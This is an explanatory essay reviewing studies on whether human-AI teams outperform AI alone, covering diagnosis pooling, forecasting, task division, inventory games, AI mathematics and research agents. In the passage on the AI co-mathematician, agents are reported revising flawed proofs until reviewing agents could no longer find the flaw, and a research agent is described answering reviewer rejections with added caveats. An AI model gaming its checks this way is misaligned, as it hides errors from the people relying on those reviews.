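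Showing people AI suggestions made their answers less useful to a team. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time alone but only 20.6% after seeing three candidate answers from Sonnet. On the items that Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the suggestions. An improved version of subtask delegation, using Gemini, had a similar effect. Participants weren't randomly assigned to these conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

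In the earlier study, suggestions hadn't reduced accuracy on questions the AI got wrong. But participants saw suggestions only when the AI was unsure, and people working alone could answer just 19% of the questions it got wrong. In the follow-up, people could answer more of these questions on their own, so suggestions had more room to reduce accuracy. Participants also rarely chose the right answer when it was shown to them. On a set of transcripts testing whether people could detect lies, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another of its candidates was right. In those cases, only 11% of participants who picked a candidate picked the right one, even though the candidates were in random order and Sonnet's top answer wasn't marked.

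Adding people's answers to a model's could raise the score more than adding another model's answers. A perfect choice between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9% on the test items, while a perfect choice between either model's answers and the people's would have scored 78% to 79%. It was hard to find a rule that could make that choice.

### Better than which people?

All of these studies recruited online workers, not experts in the subjects of the questions. Xu and colleagues note that experts could change the results considerably, especially on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. A chemist might know more of the answers that the AI misses and be better at recognising its wrong answers. These results therefore don't show whether experts improve on the frontier models of 2026.

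Even the claim that an AI outperforms people depends on how researchers measure human performance. In 2025, Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, held a contest at MIT with about forty mathematics students and specialists. Working in eight teams, they had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark that ranges from undergraduate to research-level mathematics. They could use the internet but not generative AI.

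| Contestant | Score |
|---|---|
| Average human team | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 22% |
| Best human team | 26% |
| Problems solved by at least one of the eight teams | 35% |

The AI outperformed the average team by about half a problem, lost to the best team by one problem, and solved three fewer than the eight teams combined. So the first premise of the mixing argument holds against the average team, but not against the best team or the combined teams. The combined score favors people because it gives them eight attempts at each problem, while the AI had one. But no team had specialists in all four advanced topics, so the average score is probably too low. Epoch AI suggests that a fair human score on these problems is between 20% and 30%.

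The overlap in which problems the contestants solved is more informative about team performance than their ranking. Together, the human teams solved all five problems that o4-mini solved, plus three more. In a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five as o4-mini, so combining the two AIs would have added no solutions. The contest didn't test whether an AI and a human team could recognise each other's correct solutions.

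The human scores also depend on the time limit. o4-mini needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and Epoch AI thinks people might have done much better with more time. Even so, Epoch AI predicted that AI systems would probably be clearly ahead of people on the full benchmark by the end of that year. It estimated the human score on the full benchmark at roughly 30% to 50%.

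## Does pooling independent human and AI judgments help?

Pooling means collecting a person's judgment and an AI's judgment separately, so that neither influences the other, and then combining them by a rule. In one study, adding physicians' diagnoses to those of a group of language models improved accuracy, but in another, adding an investor's forecasts to a language model's reduced it. In both studies the people and the AI worked from the same written descriptions, so private information about the cases can't explain the difference.

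### Physicians improved the models' diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) used 2,133 written cases from Human Dx, an online platform where medical professionals solve cases. Physicians, more than half of them still in training, had contributed 40,762 diagnoses. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. Each answer was a list of up to five diagnoses, with the most likely first. The researchers matched every entry to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis.

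For each list that includes a diagnosis, the pooling rule divides the weight of whoever wrote the list by the diagnosis's rank on it, then adds up the results to get the diagnosis's score. Suppose a model has a weight of 1.5 and a physician has a weight of 1. The model lists pneumonia first and a pulmonary embolism second, and the physician lists only the embolism. Pneumonia scores 1.5 and the embolism scores 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the embolism moves to the top. If the model hadn't listed the embolism, it would have scored only 1 and pneumonia would have stayed first. With these weights, one physician can change the model's top diagnosis only to one that was already high on the model's own list.

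The weights are based on members' records on the training cases, which are a fifth of the total. Each member starts with a weight of 1. When a member gets a case right, their weight rises by the share of the group that got it wrong. In a pair, being right adds 0.5 if the other member was wrong and nothing if both were right. Over many cases, the ratio of the two weights therefore approaches the break-even ratio for overrides. All physicians shared one average weight because many of them had solved few or none of the training cases.

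Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and a pool of all five outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding one physician still improved every model and the pool of five. The gain was smallest for the best model and largest for the worst.

The error rates that Zöller and colleagues report imply roughly this split between one physician and one model, per 100 cases:

| Who listed the correct diagnosis | Model with the fewest misses | Model with the most misses |
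|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 31 |
| Only the model | 25 | 15 |
| Only the physician | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 24 | 34 |

The better model listed the correct diagnosis in 66 of 100 cases and the physician in 51. If their errors had been independent, the physician would have been right in about 17 of the model's 34 misses. The physician was right in about 10, so their errors overlapped a lot, but an oracle that picked the correct diagnosis whenever either had listed it would still have scored about ten points above the model.

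Some of the gain on lists of five was easy to get. In the example above, the physician's first choice scores 1 and the model's fifth choice scores only 0.3, so a new suggestion from the physician replaces the model's fifth choice. But the physicians also improved the accuracy of the top diagnosis, where a new suggestion has to replace the model's first choice.

The results for larger groups of physicians are weaker evidence against the mixing argument. A pooled list from five physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, compared with 34% for the best single model, so the physicians did better on that measure. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in clinics, because the platform's editors may choose cases for their educational value and leave out many routine ones.

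### An investor made the venture forecasts worse

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 20 language models to predict which technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. The 30 projects launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising funds, so the final totals didn't exist yet. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and its ranking ordered the projects by how many comparisons they won.

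The study scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the money actually raised, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, which means it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Three investors with MBAs ranked all 30 projects and scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The study also recruited 346 managers, who each compared only three pairs, and merged their answers into a single ranking that scored 0.19. That ranking is weak evidence of how well a large crowd of managers could do, because it used only about 1,040 judgments, or between two and three for each possible pair.

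Csaszar and colleagues pooled two rankings by putting each evaluator's scores on the same scale and adding them with equal weight. Gemini and the best investor together scored 0.67, below the 0.74 Gemini scored alone. No other pairing of a person and a model beat its better member, and three other ways of combining the rankings gave similar results.

The researchers call this an "augmentation trap" and warn that a person with the final say can add noise to forecasts already better than hers. No one in the experiment reviewed the AI's forecasts, though. The researchers added up rankings that people and models had made separately, and they note that working together in real time might give different results. Tech Times nevertheless reported the result as a challenge to the idea that a human in the loop improves outcomes.

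### Skill, overlap and weights

The investor was much less accurate than Gemini, but that alone doesn't explain the loss. When a team adds two forecasts on the same scale with equal weight,

team's correlation with the outcome = (a + h)/√(2 + 2c),

where a and h are the correlations of the AI's and the person's forecasts with the outcome, and c is the correlation between the two forecasts. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.) With a = 0.74 and h = 0.45, the team's score of 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58. This fits the paper, which reports correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors and the top models.

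If the correlation c had been 0.2, an equally accurate investor would have raised the score to about 0.77. Equal weighting breaks even at a correlation of about 0.29. Pooling lowered the score because the investor was less accurate than Gemini and largely repeated what Gemini's ranking already contained.

Better weights wouldn't have helped much. At a correlation of 0.58, the best weight on the investor is about 4%, which raises the team's score by less than 0.001. A rule that learned its weights from a track record, as in the diagnosis study, would have turned the loss into a tie. In that study, learned weights usually did better than equal weights, but mixed groups generally beat individual physicians and models even with equal weights.

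The number of possible wrong answers probably explains much of this. If an investor and a model both misjudge a pair of projects, they must make the same mistake, because there is only one wrong order. A physician and a model that are both wrong can name different diseases, and the diagnosis study's vocabulary has more than 83,000 disorders. Zöller and colleagues found that a physician and a model were less likely to agree on the top diagnosis when both were wrong than they were overall. Because wrong diagnoses tend to differ, they add up less than correct ones, so a simple pool works even when one member is clearly weaker.

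The venture result is also less certain than it looks. A difference of 0.07 on 30 projects could easily be chance. Gemini was identified as the best of 20 models only after the results were in, so some of its 0.74 is probably luck, and nobody could have known beforehand which model to rely on. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects, without human participants, the models' old and new standings correlated at only 0.54.

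The size of the skill gap also depends on the measure. An investor cares more about finding the few big successes than about ordering the failures correctly, so Csaszar and colleagues also compared the money raised by each evaluator's top five picks with the most that any five projects raised. The best investor captured 50% of that maximum. The merged managers captured 85%, close to the 89% captured by two of the strongest models on this measure, even though the managers were far behind the models on rank correlation.

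### Why pooling beats showing people the AI's answer

In most human-AI teams, the person sees the AI's answer and then decides, so the team doesn't pool independent judgments. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a pooling rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the AI each answer separately. If they agree, the team uses their answer. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

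The researchers used ten existing datasets of yes-or-no questions, with over 41,000 human decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. They simulated the tree by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had worked without AI. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points more accurate overall.

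People working with advice could do better than the tree by adopting the AI's answer when only the AI was right, or by keeping their own when only they were right. The table applies the study's average rates to 100 cases. It covers only the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, because when they agree, the methods give the same answer if people keep an answer that the AI shares.

| Method | Right answers where only the AI was right (21 cases) | Right answers where only the person was right (13 cases) | Total |
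|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| AI alone | 21 | 0 | 21.0 |

When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A second person, brought in to break the tie and with no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of those cases. Tie-breakers were worse than the first group at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, but wrong answers were less common.

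The last row of the table shows that, on these rounded averages, the tree does much better than advice but only about as well as the AI alone. Results varied by dataset. The tree narrowed the gap where people with advice had scored below the AI and increased their lead where they had scored above it.

The tree always gives the same answer as a majority vote between two people and an AI, but the second person has to answer only when the first disagrees with the AI. They disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. If errors are independent and the AI is right 77% of the time, the average in these datasets, the tree beats the AI alone when each person is right at least 65% of the time. With the fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the same calculation predicts only about 69% for the tree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) shows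 that the method does at least as well as a majority vote of people whenever the AI is as good as they are, but this doesn't guarantee that it does as well as the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues explain the weakness of advice with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to distinguish right from wrong advice separately from her general willingness to accept advice. On the averages above, people accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Someone who couldn't tell the difference would accept both equally often. The gap corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.43 standard deviations, which is low.

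The two weaknesses need different remedies. When the AI is much better than the person, accepting more advice helps even if the person can't tell which advice is right. On the hotel reviews, people could have matched or beaten the tree just by following the AI more often. When the two are about equally good, accepting more advice doesn't help. On a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, people could have matched the tree only by getting much better at telling right advice from wrong. The model correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of 41 comparisons.

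Explanations from the AI didn't reliably improve people's discrimination. The tree was more accurate than people who saw explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all on the hotel reviews, where the tie-breakers were barely better than chance.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Pooling independent judgments avoids both problems because people answer before they see the AI's prediction or confidence.

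The tree can use two people, while the advice method uses only one, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments independent. That person's skill matters a lot. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, weak performers did 17 points better with the tree than with advice when their tie-breaker was strong, and about one point worse when the tie-breaker was weak.

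### Could a second AI take the person's place?

A second opinion from another AI usually costs much less than one from a doctor. Whether it improves accuracy as much depends on how often the two AIs make the same mistakes.

In the diagnosis study, the models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. For the top diagnosis, a pool of all five models was only about as accurate as the best model alone. Adding a physician to the best model raised its score, even though she was less accurate than most of the four other models, so her different mistakes helped more than their extra accuracy. For lists of five diagnoses, however, the pool of five models scored higher than any single model.

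*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested the same question on neuroscience research. Experts and three Llama 2 language models from Meta saw two versions of a published paper's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Each answer entered the pool as a number, with its sign showing the chosen version and its size showing the confidence. A regression on past cases set each member's weight.

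Adding a human expert improved every combination of models, and an expert paired with one model beat a pair of models. With the confidence ratings removed and only the choices kept, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. Confidence was useful here because both the humans and the models were reasonably well calibrated.

These results favour people for two reasons. The three models were different sizes of the same system, so they probably shared more errors than models from different developers would. The researchers also avoided the strongest models and the test items where models had the largest lead over people, because a much stronger teammate can make complementarity impossible.

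The venture study gives the opposite answer. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, raised Gemini's 0.74 to 0.77, whereas the best investor lowered it to 0.67. By the formula above, the two models' rankings had a correlation of about 0.77, so they overlapped more than Gemini and the investor did. But GPT-5 Mini was so much more accurate than the investor that it helped anyway. To add as much, an investor with the same overlap would have needed a score of about 0.63. (The gain from 0.74 to 0.77 wasn't statistically significant, and adding the full GPT-5 as a third model brought the score down to 0.69.)

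A less accurate person can therefore be a better partner for an AI than a second AI, but only if her errors differ enough from the first AI's to make up for the gap in skill. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reaches the same conclusion about pools of forecasters in general. It also describes an experiment in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model.

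Disagreement among estimates isn't enough to show useful diversity, because random noise can also produce it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes weakly correlated errors from a spread in the estimates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises a study by Abels and Lenaerts (2025), which tested groups of 2 to 16 members and found that mixed groups of humans and AI models beat both all-human and all-AI groups. The models were individually more accurate and the people were more varied, so mixed groups may benefit from both.

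### Do human forecasts still improve AI forecasts?

In 2024, people and language models were close enough in skill that pooling their judgments looked promising. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* describes how Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. The median forecast's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters.

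That result is out of date because it concerns models several generations old. A tie between the human and the AI is also the easiest case for pooling, because the further ahead the AI is, the less correlated their errors must be for averaging to help.

Tournaments such as ForecastBench and those on the forecasting site Metaculus compare people with AI systems, but a ranking can't show whether a combination would beat the leader. The errors of good forecasters are always highly correlated, since an unexpected election result surprises everyone. These shared surprises don't mean that people have nothing to add.

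Suppose that chance alone would give even a perfect forecaster an average squared error of 0.150. The AI's misjudgments add 0.010 and the human crowd's add 0.040, and the two sets of misjudgments are uncorrelated. The AI scores 0.160 and the crowd 0.190, and their errors have a correlation of 0.86. A pooled forecast that gives the crowd a weight of 20% still has a lower squared error than the AI alone, at 0.158. The unavoidable error is the same in every forecast, so whether pooling helps depends on how far the AI and the crowd misjudge the same events.

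An improvement of 0.002 is a fifth of the error that the AI could have avoided, but it would be very hard to detect in a tournament. The gain would reach twice its standard error only with roughly 1,200 such questions, and the 2024 tournament had 31. A small study that finds no benefit from human forecasts therefore can't rule one out.

More recent evidence is less favourable to people. The venture study is itself a forecasting tournament, and pooling human forecasts with those of 2025 models gave no gain. This agrees with the results on forecasting benchmarks in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. AI help still improves human forecasts, but this is augmentation rather than complementarity, because it doesn't show that the team beats the AI alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved human forecasts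 even when the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident.

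## Can dividing a task beat giving all of it to the AI?

Dividing a task can beat giving all of it to the AI if the person is better at some part of it, even when the AI is much better at the task as a whole. In the pooling studies, the person and the AI each answered the whole question. Under task decomposition, team members do different parts, and the finished work is something neither would have produced alone. So the mixing argument's second premise, that a team's answers are a mixture of the AI's and the person's, is false for such a team.

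### A task with five steps

Suppose a task has five steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step is independent of success at the others.

| | Each of steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 60% | 49% |
| Person | 70% | 85% | 20% |
| Team (AI does 1 to 4, person does 5) | 95% | 85% | 69% |

The last column is the product of the success rates of the five steps. For the AI, this is 0.95⁴ × 0.60 = 0.49. The AI finishes more than twice as many tasks as the person, so it would strictly outperform her on a benchmark. But the team's completion rate is 20 percentage points higher than the AI's.

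If the AI and the person each did the whole task independently, at least one of them would succeed on 59% of tasks. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would therefore score ten points below the team. The team does better because it can use the AI's first four steps on tasks where the AI would have failed at the fifth.

The team finishes 0.85/0.60 = 1.42 times as many tasks as the AI, however good the AI is at the other four steps. If the AI improved from 95% to 99% on each of those steps, it would finish 58% of tasks alone and the team would finish 82%. The person would then add 24 percentage points, up from 20. A person's help can therefore become more valuable even as the AI gets better at the task overall.

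The gain disappears once the AI reaches 85% on the fifth step, because it then finishes 69% of tasks alone. Beyond that point, giving her the step lowers the score, as the mixing argument predicts. The argument can therefore apply to a divided task, but only if the AI is at least as good as she is at every step, which a whole-task score doesn't show.

Assuming that the steps are independent probably overstates the team's advantage, since a task that is hard at one step is often hard at others too. In the extreme case, the AI would get the fifth step right only on tasks where it also got the first four right, so it would finish 60% of tasks alone. If the person's success at the fifth step were still independent of the other steps, the team would finish 69% as before, and her contribution would shrink to nine percentage points.

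### The cost of handing over

So far the example assumes that passing work between the AI and the person costs nothing. In practice she has to understand what the AI has done before she can do her step, and the AI has to understand what she sends back. Suppose there are two such hand-overs and each succeeds with probability q. The team then finishes 0.69q² of tasks, and it beats the AI only if

q² > 0.60/0.85, or q > 0.84.

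The team therefore beats the AI alone only if each hand-over succeeds more than 84% of the time. At 95% the team finishes 62% of tasks, and at 80% it finishes 44%.

Because hand-overs can fail, dividing the task also stops helping at a lower level of AI accuracy. If each hand-over succeeds 95% of the time, the team does worse than the AI alone once the AI gets the fifth step right more than 0.85 × 0.95² = 77% of the time, even though the person is still better at that step. Someone also has to divide the task correctly, and GPT-5-mini often failed to do so when it split exam questions into subtasks.

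The AI may also have other ways to improve its weak step. If a program can recognise a correct fifth step, an AI with a 60% chance of success on each of two independent attempts will succeed 84% of the time, almost as often as the person.

All of this is about accuracy, but people often divide work to save time or money. A person who hands four of the five steps to the AI saves most of her time, whether or not the result is better than the AI's. If computing time is scarce, it may make sense for people to do some of the steps even when the AI is better at every one. Economists call this comparative advantage. A worker who is worse at everything can still add to total output by freeing the better worker for other jobs. This explains why a company might keep her, but it doesn't mean her involvement makes any particular answer more accurate.

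### An inventory game that teams won

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a clear gain over the AI alone. In their classroom experiment, 69 participants played a total of 187 games in which they managed the stock of one product. In each period they decided how much to order before knowing the demand. Leftover stock cost money to hold, and customers left if the product was out of stock.

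The score is the player's profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, with losses counted as zero. A score of 1 is therefore practically impossible. A standard formula calculated a recommended order from past demand, and a language model could revise that order using the product description, the dates and recent events.

| Arrangement | Average score |
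|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula and language model, no person | 0.482 |
| Person decides after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Person decides after seeing both orders and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Model decides, with optional guidance from the person every four periods | 0.464 |

The best team scored 0.534, a statistically significant gain over the AI alone, which scored 0.482. The better single member scored 0.484, slightly above the AI, apparently because that figure uses the better of the person and the AI in each game separately. The "person alone" still saw the formula's recommendation, but this matters little here because the AI was the stronger member on average.

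The experiment is good evidence that a team can beat a stronger AI, but weaker evidence for dividing the task, because the person in the winning arrangement could change every order. The arrangement closest to a division of labour, where the person advised on strategy and the AI placed the orders, did no better than the AI alone.

Participants often departed from the AI's recommended orders just after demand jumped. In one game, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The AI didn't always detect this, and participants ordered more than it recommended. In another, they ordered fewer blazers than the AI recommended in summer and more towards autumn. The language model had used the same kinds of reasoning to improve on the formula. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the model reason in similar ways but make somewhat different mistakes, so the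 gain seems to come from their errors only partly overlapping, not from separate skills.

There were only three games, and the gain varied between them. The researchers compared each team's score with the participant's likely score alone or the AI's score, whichever was higher. The average differences were +0.048, −0.012 and +0.022, and only the first was clearly different from zero. They also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants gained from working with the AI, depending on the game. But with only about 20 people in each group, that method would usually give a figure above zero even if working with the AI didn't help them.

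The same paper has a cleaner example of dividing a task, but between two programs. In a benchmark of 1,320 simulated games, one arrangement used the language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) to forecast demand and the formula to calculate the order.

| Games | Formula alone | Model alone | Model forecasts, formula orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented demand, reliable deliveries | 0.677 | 0.630 | 0.709 |
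| Real fashion sales, reliable deliveries | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.537 |
| Unreliable deliveries | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.218 |

When deliveries were reliable, dividing the task beat using either program alone, because the model was better at anticipating demand and the formula was better at arithmetic. In the last row, each order had a one in four chance of never arriving. The formula cannot detect a lost order, so the division did much worse than the model alone. A fixed division of labour that helps can therefore start to hurt when conditions change. The division also doesn't need a person, since the two programs together are still a pure AI system.

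### Mathematicians working with an AI

In research mathematics, most reports of successful teams lack the comparison made in the inventory experiment. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a coordinating AI agent discusses a problem with a mathematician and then assigns parts of the work to other agents. Some search the literature or write code, and others attempt or review proofs.

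The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open question about finite groups from a well-known collection of problems. One group of agents produced a proof, and a reviewing agent found a gap in it. Lackenby thought the strategy was clever and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which he generalised. His part closely resembles the fifth step in the example, since the AI had done most of the work and he supplied the missing piece.

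The AI's own attempt had failed at that point, so Lackenby's idea clearly helped in that run. But Zheng and colleagues report no controlled run of the system on the same problem without him. The system might have closed the gap with more time or another attempt, especially since a reviewing agent had already suggested the method behind the draft.

Two other mathematicians contributed mainly before the proving began. Gergely Bérczi wrote the system a note that gave background on his conjectures, described known methods and suggested a direction based on his earlier experiments with another AI. The system produced proofs of two of the conjectures, but people were still checking the proofs when the paper came out. Semon Rezchikov supplied relevant papers and agreed on a precise statement of his problem, and the system then found the key lemma. He reported that other AI systems had failed with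 the same prompt, but this compares one AI with another. Zheng and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from single attempts.

Rezchikov also described a benefit unrelated to accuracy. The system helped him see quickly that one approach would not work, and he thought he could otherwise have spent a week on it.

These cases are also selected successes, and some other users found the system less effective. The paper also reports a test of the AI alone on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. With no human input after the question, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time, while its underlying model solved 19%. But no mathematicians worked with the system on those problems, so the paper doesn't compare a team with the AI alone on the same problems.

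There is some reason to expect teams would have done better. Zheng and colleagues say that current models are far worse than people at judging how to handle an unexpected difficulty. Their agents sometimes revised a flawed proof until the reviewing agents could no longer find the flaw, or got stuck in endless rounds of revision. A mathematician who steps in at such moments might help a great deal, but the paper doesn't measure how much.

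### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could try any system. The AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided them. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems the company used human judgment to choose the best of a few attempts. This choice affects the final answer, so those entries came from a human-AI team.

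The organisers ran the second round themselves. They gave each of four systems ten problems and up to 24 hours to answer, with no further interaction (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). People chose and stated the problems, and 30 experts were available to referee the answers. The best system solved six problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*), and the four systems together solved seven.

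That article's headline is true but not very informative, because the organisers accepted only problems that their contributors had already solved, which guaranteed a human score of ten out of ten. A mathematician seeing the ten problems for the first time, with 24 hours to work on them, might well have solved fewer than six.

The test had no teams either, but the referees' verdicts suggest where a team might have gained. On two of the three unsolved problems, at least one answer needed "major revisions", meaning that the approach might work but would take substantial human effort to repair. Abouzaid and colleagues also note that the systems often treated routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Dividing a proof should help most when an AI works this way. If mathematicians had repaired one such answer to each of the two problems, the number solved would have risen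 from seven to nine.

By October, there was much less room for such a gain. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten new problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems. (First Proof says ProofCouncil solved two more than in June, which implies a June score of seven, but Castelvecchi gives six.) Under the rules in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system again had one attempt per question and no interaction, so this was another test of AI alone.

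A person working with ProofCouncil, which combines several AI models, could have raised its score by at most one problem, but might still have improved the papers. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for their writing, and three of the ten lacked adequate citations. Astra alone left three problems unsolved, two more than ProofCouncil, but its run cost $36 compared with ProofCouncil's $1,888. First Proof didn't test whether a mathematician working with Astra could have matched ProofCouncil's score for less money.

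### Problems that nobody had solved

AI can sometimes solve problems that people working alone have not. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and in September OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. But solving an open problem doesn't show that an AI would outperform a human-AI team working on the same problem.

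Mathematicians were already close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem before AI solved it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that the episode could have shown the power of human-AI collaboration but turned into a battle. A human-AI team might also have found the proof, perhaps in a form that people could learn from more easily. The human contribution to the AI's proof is also disputed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

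In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people have much less to check. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, and nobody had yet done so when the paper was written. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

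People appear to have steered the model little. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that the model worked from a single prompt per problem, with a few exceptions that include a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check this for the rest. The model left more than 3,600 of the problems unsolved, and there seems to be no published comparison showing how many of those a mathematician working with the same model could have solved.

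Counts of successes can't fill this gap. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a public register of AI work on problems posed by Erdős. Depending on the count, it lists 116 or 132 cases of human-AI collaboration, compared with 57 or 61 where the AI worked essentially alone and nobody identified comparable earlier work. The survey warns that these numbers aren't success rates. Mathematicians may have tried more problems together with an AI, and the entries include different kinds of work.

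According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. This shows that mathematicians find AI useful, but not whether the AI would do better or worse without them.

A mathematician may approach a proof differently from another copy of the AI. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with a standard human version, by which earlier results each proof cited. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and differences were more likely on more complex propositions. People could therefore plausibly find some proofs that repeated AI attempts miss. But all of these propositions already had proofs, and proving a known result differently doesn't show that a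 person would succeed where the AI fails.

### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

In AI research, the AI's strengths and weaknesses seem to follow the same pattern as in the five-step example. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

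Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers and run hundreds of experiments, and the authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable. The agents failed mainly at judging which ideas to pursue and when to start again. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It responded to repeated rejections from its reviewing agent by adding caveats to the drafts instead of changing its approach.

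A whole-task score hides this pattern, because a rejected paper counts as a failure even if most of the steps behind it succeeded. The pattern suggests an obvious division of labour, in which a researcher chooses the direction and the agent runs the experiments. An hour of the authors' advice on the first day might have prevented some of the worst choices.

Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that arrangement. People wrote the research questions, helped set the budgets and graded the papers, but gave no advice on the research itself. They intervened three times during the runs, to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The study shows that the AI alone fell short of the standard, but it doesn't show whether a team would have reached it or would have beaten the authors working without AI.

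The evidence is also limited, since it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, but both models now have successors.

A direct test would give the same agents the same questions with and without a researcher's advice. It would need far more than two papers or ten theorems. Even if advice raised the success rate from 49% to 69%, as in the five-step example, the test would need about 90 tasks in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

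## How long does human help last as AI improves?

Most experiments compare a human-AI team with one AI at one point in time, so they can't show how the value of human help changes as the AI improves. Chess has a longer record. People have played it in teams with computers since 1998, when computers rivalled the world champion, and computers are now far stronger than any human. People probably kept improving the computers' play for about ten years after computers became the better players. Nobody seems to have measured when that help ended, or whether it has ended completely.

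### From Kasparov's experiment to ZackS

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called "Advanced Chess". Each player had a PC running a chess engine (a program that analyses positions and suggests moves). A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but in León they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that the engines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match doesn't test the mixing argument, though, because no engine played alone.

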